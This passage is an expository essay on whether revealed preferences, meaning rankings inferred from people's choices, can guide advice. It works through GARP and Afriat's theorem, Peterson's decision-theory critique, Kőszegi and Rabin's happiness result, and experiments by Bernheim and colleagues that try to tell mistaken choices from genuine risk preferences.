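# Revealed preference and normative advice: when people's choices are a good guide to helping them, and when they are not

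## What revealed preference is and what advice needs

Revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. Someone who could have had tea or coffee and took tea reveals a preference for tea. Economists developed the idea to study shoppers, whose purchases can be recorded without asking them what they feel. They later applied it to welfare economics, the study of whether policies make people better or worse off, where they commonly treat what people choose as evidence of what is good for them. A financial adviser who infers a client's tastes from past investments does the same on a smaller scale.

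Deriving a ranking from a list of choices is mostly mathematics, and the central theorem dates from 1967. A helper, meaning anyone or anything that recommends or acts on a person's behalf, must also get from that ranking to advice. This step requires further assumptions about people, which economists and philosophers still dispute.

### From purchases to a ranking

Economists once thought people chose whatever gave them the most pleasure, and they called the amount of pleasure "utility". But nobody could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should therefore settle for orderings, which show that a person likes one thing more than another but not by how much. By the 1930s this was a common view, though economists still thought of the ordering as something in the person's mind.

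By 1938 economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, but they still made assumptions about the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for another. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that introspection could not supply these either. He proposed starting with purchases and defining preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists have mostly kept the mathematics without adopting the definition, although *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) still defends an essentially behavioural reading of preference.

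The mathematics starts from one consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. A bundle is a list of quantities, such as three apples and one loaf. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase ranks x at least as high as y. If y would have cost strictly less, the purchase ranks x strictly higher, since the shopper could have had y and something extra. In the version given in *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019), the axiom forbids one purchase from ranking x at least as high as y while another ranks y strictly above x.

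To illustrate the rule, suppose that on Monday apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and a shopper buys three apples and one loaf, written (3,1). On Tuesday apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and the shopper buys one apple and three loaves, (1,3).

| | Cost of (3,1) | Cost of (1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (2,1) | 7 | 5 |
| Tuesday, prices (1,2) | 5 | 7 |

On Monday the shopper spent 7 on the apples when the other bundle cost only 5. So (3,1) ranks strictly above (1,3). On Tuesday the shopper spent 7 on the loaves when Monday's bundle cost only 5, and the ranking flips. Each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so no single ranking fits both days. (The shopper has also managed to buy more of whichever good was dearer, twice.)

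If the two purchases are swapped, the shopper buys (1,3) on Monday for 5, when (3,1) would have cost 7, and (3,1) on Tuesday for 5, when (1,3) would have cost 7. The choices no longer conflict, because on each day the shopper spent too little to buy the other bundle and so did not turn it down. This assumes that the shopper had no more money than they spent, which Echenique admits is sometimes questionable. A shopper with 20 in hand could have afforded either bundle on both days.

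Comparing purchases two at a time can miss an inconsistency. A person might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no two of those choices contradict each other. Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule in 1950 to cover such loops. The version now generally used, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), forbids any chain of purchases in which each ranks at least as high as the next and the last ranks strictly above the first. Because a violation requires that strict ranking, a person who likes two bundles equally may buy either without breaking the rule.

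Samuelson and Houthakker both imagined an observer who knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Real observers have a few receipts. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, tell the story, it was Sydney Afriat who in 1967 moved the theory to finite data. Afriat's theorem concerns utility functions, which in this modern sense are just rules that give each bundle a number, higher for bundles that rank higher. A finite list of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function gives every purchase at least as high a number as anything else the shopper could have afforded at the time. (Concave means, roughly, that the function never scores a mixture of two bundles below the average of their scores.)

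Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the theory would rule out nothing without the requirement that more is better, because a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

The theorem also comes with a way of finding the function. GARP holds exactly when one can assign each purchase t a utility number u<sub>t</sub> and a positive weight λ<sub>t</sub> so that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

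u<sub>s</sub> ≤ u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

For the shopper in the original story, the bracket equals 5 − 7 = −2 in both directions, so u<sub>2</sub> must be at most u<sub>1</sub> − 2λ<sub>1</sub>, and u<sub>1</sub> at most u<sub>2</sub> − 2λ<sub>2</sub>. Each utility would have to be smaller than the other, which is impossible. After the swap, the bracket is +2 in both directions, and setting both utilities to 0 and both weights to 1 satisfies both inequalities. The resulting function gives a apples and b loaves the smaller of 2a + b − 5 and a + 2b − 5. Both purchases get 0, and nothing the shopper could have bought with either day's spending gets more.

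But the inequalities would also hold if we set the utility of the loaf-heavy bundle to 1 and left the other at 0, or did the reverse. The same two receipts fit a shopper who prefers the apples, one who prefers the loaves, and one who does not care. So even though the purchases pass the test perfectly, they don't show a helper which of the two bundles to give this shopper. A shopper who misreads the same label in the same way every week can also satisfy GARP for years, so passing the test doesn't show that someone chooses wisely.

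### What people do, what they ought to do, and what would help

Whether purchases fit a utility function is a descriptive question, but advice also raises normative and prescriptive ones. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky distinguished the three in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988). Descriptive work studies how people actually choose and is tested against observed choices. Normative work sets out how an ideally rational person would choose. It is judged by whether its account of rational choice is acceptable, so a survey showing that people choose otherwise does not refute it. Prescriptive work looks for ways to help real people, who get anxious and cannot do long sums in their heads, choose better, and it is judged by whether their decisions improve.

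Their medical example shows how much the wording of a question can change people's answers. Researchers asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose a treatment. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, all live through it, 79 are alive after a year and 26 after five. Some respondents read how many people survived, and others read the equivalent numbers of deaths. Among those who read about survivors, 37% chose B, compared with 61% of those who read about deaths.

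The descriptive finding is that wording changes people's choices, so a doctor trying to follow a patient's revealed preference would find two that conflict. Because the two versions carry identical information, it is hard to defend answering them differently, but that alone does not settle whether A or B is the better choice. The doctor still has to present the figures in some form. Giving both counts together is an obvious remedy, but respondents who saw both answered much like those who had seen only deaths. When the researchers showed people their own inconsistency, most were inclined to change one of their answers but could not tell which.

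Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, gives a reason for keeping the normative question separate from the descriptive one. If a theorist assumes that people are rational and infers the standard of good choice from what they do, every choice counts as correct and nobody ever needs help. This is a serious problem for using revealed preference as the standard of advice, though perhaps not a fatal one. A helper could still use a person's past choices to predict what they would pick from options they have not yet seen, which would spare them the search but also repeat any errors in those past choices.

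Baron also warns against the opposite confusion, handing people the normative theory and telling them to apply it. Calculation takes time, which can outweigh the benefit of a better decision. Good help may not require the person to calculate anything. For example, an employer can make a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan instead of company shares, so that a new employee who never opens the paperwork ends up with what is usually the wiser choice.

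The main normative standard for decisions under uncertainty is expected utility. List the ways the world might turn out, give each a probability p, and let u(x) be a number for how good outcome x is by the decision maker's own lights. The expected utility of an option that yields x<sub>1</sub> in the first case, x<sub>2</sub> in the second and so on is

EU = p<sub>1</sub>u(x<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + p<sub>n</sub>u(x<sub>n</sub>),

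and the rational choice is the option with the highest total. If u is the square root of the money received, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, while a certain 40 is worth about 6.3. This person takes the 40, although the gamble pays 50 on average, and nothing irrational has happened; the bend in u is what it means here to dislike risk. Nobody has to carry such numbers around in their head. As Bell and colleagues explain, anyone whose comparisons are complete and transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and who ignores whatever two gambles have in common, must choose as if maximising some such sum. Those are demanding conditions, and Echenique shows that purchases have to pass a stricter test than GARP to fit the formula. Someone averse to risk who arranges to have more money if it rains than if it shines, for instance, must either think rain more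 likely or have found money-if-it-rains cheaper to buy. Real choices often violate the theory.

### Four things that one order can mix up

A man in a Thai restaurant orders number forty-two, which he misremembers as the prawn curry, and gets pork noodles. The curry always gives him heartburn and a bad night, though he has never realised that it is the cause. The chicken soup would have suited him best, because he likes it nearly as much and would have slept well. He has also promised his daughter not to eat meat or fish this month, and the tofu is the only dish that keeps that promise.

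He chose the noodles but preferred the curry, meaning that he himself ranked it first among the dishes. The soup was best for his welfare, or how well his life goes for him. The tofu was best in moral value, which includes what he owes to other people as well as what is good for him. A waiter who keeps careful records of his orders will recommend the pork noodles next time. Asking him would instead produce a stated preference, "prawn curry", which clears up the confusion over the number but doesn't address the heartburn.

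The waiter needs to know the man's normative preference, the ranking that ought to guide advice to him, whatever he orders. It is not obvious which dish ranks first, and philosophers disagree about what welfare is. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) sorts the leading accounts into those based on mental states such as pleasure, those based on the satisfaction of people's own preferences, and those that list goods, such as health and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them. If welfare depends on preferences, the case for the soup has to rest on what the man would want if he knew what the curry does to him.

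Much of economics has managed without these distinctions. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes what it calls the received view, which holds that people choose only what they prefer and that satisfying a preference makes the person better off. Economists could then measure welfare by observing choices. The view is appealing because choices are easier to observe than welfare. Fanciullo suspects that this convenience may be the only reason to hold it, since people sometimes act purely from duty and sometimes prefer to accept a harm so that someone else avoids it. Hausman, who wrote a 2012 book on how economists use the idea of preference, also rejects defining welfare by preferences or preferences by choices.

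Still, people's choices are often a good guide to what to advise them. A woman who has tried every coffee on the menu and bought the same one every morning for ten years almost certainly prefers and enjoys it, and a barista who starts making it when she walks in is doing her a favour. In the restaurant, the same reasoning fails at every step, because the man did not prefer what he chose, would not have been best off with what he preferred, and had promised not to order the dish that was best for him. A helper therefore needs to know when each step from "chose it" to "should be advised to have it" holds.

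## Can preferences read off choices yield advice?

The case for basing advice on people's choices is short enough to write out in full:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. What people prefer is better for them.
3. A helper should recommend what is better for them.
4. So a helper should recommend what they would choose.

The conclusion follows if "prefer" means the same thing in the first two lines, but much of the trouble with the argument comes from that word.

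### Testing the premises

People act on their beliefs as well as their preferences, as the man in the Thai restaurant did when he ordered pork noodles. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado.

An observer can misread a choice even when the person choosing has made no mistake. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which two neighbours, Tony and Vince, both decline to help pay for a Christmas fair. Tony wants a fair but expects nobody else to contribute. Vince hates Christmas fairs. An organiser could help Tony by telling him that forty households have already paid, but the same news would be of no use to Vince.

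Premise 2 fails whenever people care about something besides their own lives. A woman might give up her holidays to protect a coral reef because she wants it to survive for centuries. She prefers this to the holidays, but it is hard to see how the reef's survival long after her death makes her own life go better. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people also keep promises when doing so leaves them worse off. The premise also fails when people don't know the effects of what they prefer, like the man in the restaurant whose curry gives him heartburn.

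Restricting premise 2 to preferences that are well informed and concern the person's own life makes it more believable, but makes premise 1 less believable by about as much. This is because people choose on all their preferences, including the ignorant ones and the ones about reefs.

Premise 3 looks the safest, though it too needs qualification. A man who asks a lawyer how to give his house to his sister isn't asking whether he would be better off keeping it. A doctor might refuse antibiotics that would help a patient slightly, because each prescription makes resistant bacteria a little more likely for everyone else. If the person wants to know what would be good for them, and nobody else has much at stake, premise 3 is hard to deny, and the argument then depends on the first two premises.

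### When no choice can be wrong

An economist can make premise 1 true by definition. If preferring x to y just means choosing x when y is available, people always choose what they prefer, and Sam prefers the wasabi. But then no single choice can be wrong, which is the problem Baron raised, and the economist can only advise clients to choose whatever they are going to choose anyway.

The helper can still criticise an inconsistent pattern of choices, such as taking tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Reversing any one choice would remove the inconsistency, but the top drink would be coffee if the person reversed the first choice, cocoa if the second, and tea if the third. The inconsistency therefore gives the helper no reason to recommend one drink over the others.

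The person may also deny any inconsistency. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter, describing the options more finely can remove a cycle like this. "Tea when I could have had coffee" and "tea when I could have had cocoa" become different options, and a person can consistently rank one at the top and the other at the bottom. To rule this out, the philosopher John Broome proposed rational requirements of indifference, which forbid people to prefer one outcome to another when the difference between them is not worth caring about. This seems right for the tea. But somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about, and they can't base that judgment on the choices, because those are what the two sides are arguing over.

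Consistent choices can still be bad ones, as when a shopper misreads the same label every week. A calculation can also be consistent and still produce a bad answer. When the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to find an optimal diet, the resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar a day.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez adds that a theory built on revealed preference gives little guidance in new situations. Someone buying a first house has no earlier house purchases to be consistent with, so almost any choice would satisfy the theory. Buchak (2009) sets out this argument and two attempts to avoid it in a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*.

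One possible solution is to count only "considered" preferences, those on which a person's choices and words agree. Suppose a man says he prefers cycling to work but drives every morning. He has to decide which preference to endorse, and according to Bermúdez this is a new decision, which he can't make until he knows his considered preference between the two endorsements. In practice he may well decide quickly by thinking about his knees or his weight. But then he is relying on reasons for cycling or driving, and the definition of a considered preference doesn't include such reasons.

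The other option is to let utility measure how good outcomes really are, so that a helper could criticise even a single choice. Bermúdez objects that people can't use such a measure when deliberating, since they have access to what is good only through their own beliefs. Buchak answers that a theory may be able to assess choices without being able to guide them, because an assessor can know things that the chooser doesn't. Helpers often do know such things. A doctor who knows how the curry affects the man can see that he is about to order badly, but this knowledge comes from studying stomachs and could not have come from the man's past orders.

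### The client who has already ranked everything

On the orthodox view of expected utility theory, which Easwaran describes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, a person's ranking of uncertain acts comes first. Theorists then derive probabilities and utilities from that ranking, provided that it obeys the axioms. So although the theory supplies numbers to maximise, it may not offer more than a consistency check.

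This is a problem for anyone who wants advice. In 2009 the philosopher Martin Peterson gave the example of a forty-year-old woman who asks whether to divorce her husband. In the passage, which the forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes, the standard approach has her rank a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and then check that the whole ranking is consistent. If it is, she is "free to do whatever she likes". Her utility function only reproduces the answer about the divorce that she gave when she drew up the ranking. If her ranking breaks the axioms, she has no utility function to maximise, as Thoma points out.

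A decision analyst would reply that no real client ranks everything first. The client answers a few easy questions, and the analyst uses the answers to work out a hard one. Suppose a client says that an even chance of 0 or 1,000 is worth exactly as much as 400 for certain. The analyst is free to fix the ends of the scale, so let u(0) = 0 and u(1000) = 1. Then

u(400) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

Now the client has to choose between a 70% chance of 400 and a 40% chance of 1,000, with nothing otherwise. The expected utilities are

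0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40,

so the analyst recommends the 40% chance of 1,000. One can check this without any utilities. The client regards 400 as worth the same as an even chance of 1,000, so a 70% chance of 400 is worth the same as a 70% chance of an even chance of 1,000. That is a 35% chance of 1,000, and 40% is better.

This is real advice, since the client never ranked the two gambles and may have been leaning towards the 70% chance because it was more likely to pay something. So Peterson's complaint is too strong if it means that a utility function can never help people with a choice they haven't already made.

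But consider what happens if the client hears the recommendation and still wants the 70% chance of 400. That preference conflicts with the earlier answer, and there are several ways to remove the conflict. The client could give in. Or the client could decide that 400 is really worth a 58% chance of 1,000 instead of a 50% chance, which raises the first gamble to about 0.41 and reverses the advice. The client could even reject the rule that let the analyst swap 400 for a gamble of equal worth. (Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its best-known axioms, kept the axioms in a similar case and corrected his own choice.)

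The analyst accepts the answer to the easy question on the grounds that simple choices are more trustworthy than complex ones. This is plausible, since the easy question involved only one gamble and required no multiplication. But both answers came from the same client, and nothing in the answers shows which is more reliable. The analyst is relying on a view about when people think clearly, and that view may be false for some clients. A bookmaker who has priced 70% chances every day for twenty years might be better at judging those than at imagining a guaranteed 400.

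Peterson's remedy is to start from the outcomes. The woman would say how good and how likely each possible future is, and the theory would combine these judgments into a recommendation about the divorce. Thoma describes a similar approach among realists about utility, who take utility to measure how strongly a person desires something. This approach avoids the circularity if people can tell by introspection how strong their desires are, an assumption economists gave up a century ago.

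Peterson also proposed getting the numbers by asking people how likely they think they are to choose each thing. On this method, someone who expects to choose salmon over tuna two times out of three values salmon twice as much. A commenter on the forum post shows how this goes wrong. Suppose you think the odds are three to one that you would take a certain photograph over $20, and even odds that you would take it over $30. The method then implies that $30 has three times the utility of $20, and that you should expect to choose $20 over $30 one time in four.

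### Whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices

The emptiness problem arises from treating preference as choice, so one might avoid it by refusing to equate the two. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to do so. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourists, for whom a preference only describes how someone tends to behave, from mentalists, for whom it is a real state of mind that helps produce the behaviour. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the behaviourist side in their case for "mindless economics", which holds that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up broken pots to learn how the people who used them lived.

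Thoma defends behaviourism more carefully than Gul and Pesendorfer do, conceding that beliefs matter. On Thoma's view, economists should describe Sam's option as Sam saw it, as a spoonful of apparent avocado. The description should also include any feature that would change the choice if Sam believed it was present. Economists can then keep treating preference as choice, without saying what motivated the person.

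Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives two reasons for leaving the psychology behind choices out of the theory. First, people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and long deliberation, and a theory that ignores these differences can cover all of them, as well as the rats and pigeons to which researchers have also applied it. Second, the theory has to describe preferences very finely. Thoma imagines a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, the theory needs a preference for coffee-on-a-day-without-a-meeting, an attitude she probably never formed.

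Hausman offers the main mentalist alternative. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a person's own ranking of the options based on everything they think matters, including duty. The ranking does not have to be wise or even carefully considered. Together with the person's beliefs about what is available, it causes their choice.

Beck sides with the mentalists and argues that the advantages Thoma describes do not require behaviourism. A mentalist can define a preference as whatever inside a person turns beliefs and circumstances into choices, and leave the details to psychologists. That definition covers habits as well as deliberation, and a preference can lead the woman to switch to tea before a meeting even if she is not aware of the whole mechanism.

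Beck also doubts that Thoma has avoided motives. Economists have to include the meeting in the description of the coffee and leave out the colour of the cup, and the obvious explanation is that the person choosing cares about the meeting and not the colour. Thoma could answer that an experimenter can discover which features change her choices without asking why. But a helper who meets her on the morning of her first job interview has no such experiment to rely on. If the helper has seen her only on quiet days, "she chooses coffee over tea" will fit every choice the helper has seen, but a helper who relies on it will give her the wrong drink.

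Another dispute is over whether preferences can explain choices. If her preference for the vegetarian dish just is her choosing it, then it can't explain why she chose it. Vredenburgh, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), responds that economists can explain choices by unifying them, without naming causes. That might be enough for someone summarising a market, but no summary of who paid would distinguish Tony's refusal from Vince's. A helper usually wants to change something, by passing on a fact or removing an obstacle, and has to know what produced the choice to guess what the change will do.

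So the mentalists seem to have the better case when the aim is to give advice. But the four-step argument fails even if they are right, because no single meaning of "prefer" makes its first two premises both true.

| What "prefers" means | Do people choose what they prefer? | Is what they prefer better for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses (the behaviourist reading) | Yes, by definition | The definition gives no reason to think so |
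| Ranks higher, all things considered (Hausman) | Yes, if they know what their options are | Not when duties or other people affect the ranking |
| Expects to be better off with | Often not | Yes, when they predict correctly |

### Why perfect choosers do not reveal what makes them happy

Suppose people never make mistakes and always choose whatever will make them happiest. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) prove that even then, an observer with unlimited data on their choices could not work out which situations are good for them.

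In their deliberately absurd example, a woman's happiness depends on both what she gets and what she could have had. The numbers below are only for illustration.

| What is available | What she gets | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Only a painful early death | Death | 3 |
| Death or cake | Cake | 2 |
| Death or cake | Death | 1 |

She takes the cake whenever she can, which is rational because 2 is more than 1. Yet she would be happiest if death were unavoidable. Letting her choose between the two menus does not help. Cake is still available while she decides, so she is already in the situation where cake is her best option, and she picks the menu that has it.

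Common sense rules this woman out, as Kőszegi and Rabin agree, but the same problem affects every record of choices. Let h(x|X) be how happy someone is with option x when they choose it from menu X. A rational person facing menu X picks the x with the highest h(x|X). If we add a million to h for every option on one menu, the order of the options on that menu stays the same, so the person chooses exactly as before, but that menu is now the best one to be given. No amount of choice data can rule out this possibility, even data about choices between menus, or between menus of menus.

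Economists normally avoid this problem by assuming that happiness with an outcome does not depend on what else was available, so h(x|X) = h(x|Y) whenever x is on both menus. If people are also rational, their choices do show which situations are better. Kőszegi and Rabin think the assumption is close enough to the truth for much of economics, but they point out that it is an assumption about psychology, which economists cannot learn from the choices themselves.

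Basing advice on people's choices is less safe when other people are involved. Someone who always shares money when given the chance may enjoy sharing, or may do it because they would feel guilty refusing and wish nobody had asked. If an assistant notices that an employer gives to every charity collector at the door and starts inviting more of them, this might make the employer happy or miserable.

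Envy raises the same difficulty. In experiments that Kőszegi and Rabin describe, most people would rather receive $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. They may choose this even if they mind a great deal about getting less than the stranger, because they think it mean to take $15 from someone in order to feel better. Such people would be happier if someone else gave them each $10, though they would never choose that themselves. There is some evidence that people do mind. When George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people how satisfied they would be with various settlements of a dispute, they reported less satisfaction when the other side got more and their own share stayed the same.

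Kőszegi and Rabin's result is less of a problem for a helper who only has to recommend an option from a fixed menu to a perfectly rational person. By assumption, that person would choose whatever on the menu will make them happiest. But helpers often change the menu by adding an option, banning one, or making the decision themselves. They then need to compare situations that the person's choices cannot rank.

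Kőszegi and Rabin suggest using measures of happiness for these comparisons, although they doubt that anyone can yet measure happiness with confidence. They also warn that finding non-smokers happier than smokers does not show that a smoking ban would make people happier, because those who choose to smoke may differ from those who don't in other ways. It is better to compare everyone who lives under one set of rules with everyone who lives under another. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan did something close to this with tobacco taxes. They used statistics to identify people who were likely to smoke, and found that these people were happier where the taxes were higher. Some of them may have been making a mistake when they smoked, and others may have disliked being able to buy cigarettes so cheaply, but someone setting the tax does not need to know which.

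## How to tell a mistaken choice from an unusual preference

Someone advising a single smoker usually needs to know why that person smokes, though someone setting a tobacco tax may not. Suppose a man and a woman buy the same packet of cigarettes every morning. The man believes that filters make cigarettes harmless, while the woman knows the risks as well as any doctor and thinks the pleasure is worth them. Telling the man the truth about filters would help him, but the woman already knows it. An adviser who treated her smoking as a mistake would be replacing her preference with the adviser's own.

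### Three ways for a choice to go wrong

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would have chosen differently. The planner has no hindsight, so leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 5% does not become improvable because it rained. The man in the Thai restaurant did make an improvable choice, because he wanted prawn curry and the menu in front of him showed that number forty-two was a different dish.

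In their notation, a person picks an action x from a set X. Given the information I, each action leads to consequences y with probabilities F(y | x, I), and u measures how good such a spread of consequences is by the person's own standards. The best choice is the x in X that makes

u(F(· | x, I))

as large as possible.

A woman choosing a phone contract could make several kinds of mistake. She might overlook the contracts on the second page, and so choose from a smaller set Z instead of X, or believe that calls abroad are free when they are not, which replaces F with a false G. Bernheim and colleagues call both of these characterisation failures. She might know every contract and its terms but stop comparing after the fourth, which is an optimisation failure. Or she might pursue the wrong objective, v instead of u, and choose the smartest handset when by her own standards the cost matters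 more. They call this a judgment failure.

A judgment failure is easy to define but very hard to prove. Take the claim that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health. A researcher could show that the drinkers care about their health but never think of it in the shop, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't grasp what those risks would mean for their daily lives. Any of these would be a good reason to distrust their choices, but each is evidence that they overlooked or misunderstood a consequence rather than gave it too little weight. If someone considers and understands all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, the researcher has no further facts to confront them with.

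Even cases that look like clear examples of a wrong objective tend to be explainable as mistaken beliefs about how to achieve a reasonable one. A lawyer who regrets twenty years of chasing promotions may have had the wrong aim, or she may have wanted to be happy all along and wrongly expected promotions to make her so. A researcher could test that expectation by asking junior lawyers how they think a promotion will feel and asking again once they have it. It is much less clear what would show that her aim was wrong. Bernheim and colleagues therefore look only for failures to understand the options or to find the best one.

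They say "improvable" instead of "mistaken" because some flawed choices are sensible. A shopper who always grabs the same toothpaste may pay thirty cents too much but save five minutes, and would happily defend the habit. The habit isn't a mistake, but someone who compared prices once for a thousand shoppers could still do better for all of them. "Improvable" covers all mistakes as well as sensible shortcuts like this one, and researchers can rarely tell whether a given shortcut was worth taking.

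People can also choose well by luck, as when a driver misreads the map and ends up on the faster road. An observer can't infer from that choice which road the driver wanted. This matters because analysts use these diagnoses to discard suspect choices, and they treat the rest, the welfare-relevant domain, as evidence of what the person values.

### Testing whether people understood

The usual way to find choices that could be improved is to check whether people know the relevant facts. One example from Bernheim and colleagues is a 2015 study of headache remedies by Bart Bronnenberg and others. A shop's own-label painkiller has the same active ingredient as the famous brand and costs less. In the study, the average shopper bought the famous brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists only 9%. Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than their knowledge of painkillers, so this is weaker evidence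 than an experiment. Still, it is hard to think of another difference that would produce such a gap, and the most likely explanation is that many people who buy the brand would stop if they knew what pharmacists know. Pharmacists who still buy the brand may just like it.

Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions to see how well this kind of test works and how it compares with two newer methods. They asked about gambles because people's choices between them show two regular patterns that standard theory has trouble explaining.

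In a typical task, a participant chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. In a companion task, the certain amount was $25. Someone who cared only about the average would gamble in the first task and take the $25 in the second, and so would play safe half the time. Participants played safe 74% of the time. This small-stakes risk aversion is puzzling because a few dollars barely change a person's wealth.

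The other pattern, the common ratio effect, appears when the experimenter divides both chances by five, so that the choice is between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utilities are now 0.2 × u(23) and 0.16 × u(30), which are the original u(23) and 0.8 × u(30) each multiplied by 0.2. Under expected utility theory, anyone who chose the certain $23 should therefore choose the 20% chance of $23. But people chose the $23 option 15 percentage points less often when both options were risky.

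The researchers described each gamble as a bag of coloured tickets. Before each decision, many participants filled in a table giving the chance of drawing each colour and what it would pay. They got 11% of these tables wrong. The two patterns were stronger among people who filled in the tables correctly, whereas they should have been weaker if misunderstanding caused them. People with correct tables played safe 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those with errors, and their common ratio effect was 15 points, compared with 8.

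This seems to be good evidence that people really do dislike small risks, though the test may have missed some errors. To find out how many, the researchers gave the same people tasks without risk. Every ticket in a bag now paid the same amount, sometimes written as a sum to work out. For example, people might choose between $23 and $(0.8 × 30). The right answer was the larger amount. People with correct tables chose it 97% of the time and people with incorrect tables 65% of the time, so the tables did help predict who would make mistakes. Yet about a quarter of all the wrong choices came from people with correct tables.

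Taking a bag that pays $23 after writing down that the other pays $24 seems odd, but some people probably did not trust their own arithmetic and preferred an amount they could simply read. A questionnaire about tickets cannot detect that. Adding questions would not fully solve the problem, since people care about different things. Asking everyone for a gamble's average payout would identify some people who wanted to know it and got it wrong, but it would also classify people who never cared about the average as mistaken.

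### Asking how sure they are

Another method is to let people identify their own possible mistakes. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and an analyst using this method would discard the choices that participants rated low. People who doubt a decision may well be right to, but high confidence doesn't show that a choice is sound, since people hold many false beliefs confidently.

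People chose the safe option in only 43% of the choices where they rated their confidence below 50, compared with 78% of the rest. A critic of risk aversion would expect the opposite. The common ratio effect was reversed among the low-confidence choices, at −15 points, and was +19 points among the others. Anyone who trusted the ratings would have to conclude that it is a mistake not to be risk averse.

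Bernheim and colleagues suspected that people who said they were unsure about a choice were doubting how it would turn out rather than whether it was the right decision. A surgeon, for example, can be sure that operating is right without being confident that the patient will live. The researchers therefore asked 600 new participants to explain their doubts by rating eight possible reasons. In half of the risky choices, the top reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut, came top in only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of choices without risk. The 22% rose only to 38% when the question was reworded to ask how certain people were that the choice was their best decision given their preferences and the available information.

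Low confidence thus means different things in different kinds of choice, but a helper can still learn from it by asking what the client is unsure about. The doubt is a reason to distrust the choice if the client is unsure they understood the fees, but not if they are unsure the shares will go up.

### Looking for the same pattern without risk

The third method tests whether a pattern in people's choices between gambles is a mistake. The analyst builds a similar task in which the same pattern can only be an error. If people show the pattern there too, the analyst infers that it was also an error in the original choices.

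The riskless tickets also help distinguish mistakes from preferences. Participants who filled in their tables only after making all their choices took a certain amount over a gamble 76% of the time, and picked the matching option in the riskless versions 64% of the time. The common ratio effect was 17 points with risk and 14 without. On this evidence, both the tendency to take the certain amount and the common ratio effect would be errors.

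| Test | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|
| Did people understand the options? | They are not errors, since they are stronger among people who understood |
| How confident were they? | It is the choices without the patterns that look like errors |
| Does the pattern appear without risk? | They are errors |

A pension adviser who relied on the matching test would move cautious clients into riskier funds, while one who relied on the confidence ratings would move bold clients into safer ones.

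In the best-known use of the matching method, the economist Ryan Oprea asked people how much various sets of 100 boxes were worth to them (*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, 2024). In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. When the set was a lottery, the experimenter paid out the contents of one box chosen at random. When it was what Oprea calls a mirror, the experimenter paid the average of all 100 boxes, which was always $22.50.

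People typically pay more than the expected value for a small chance of a gain and less than the expected value for a large one. Their attitude to risk reverses with losses, so they will pay more than $2.50 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes this pattern as overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. It also holds that losses affect people more than equal gains. Economists have long disagreed about whether the theory describes what people want or how they go wrong. A helper needs to know which it is to judge whether a client who overpays for insurance against an unlikely loss is buying peace of mind or making an error.

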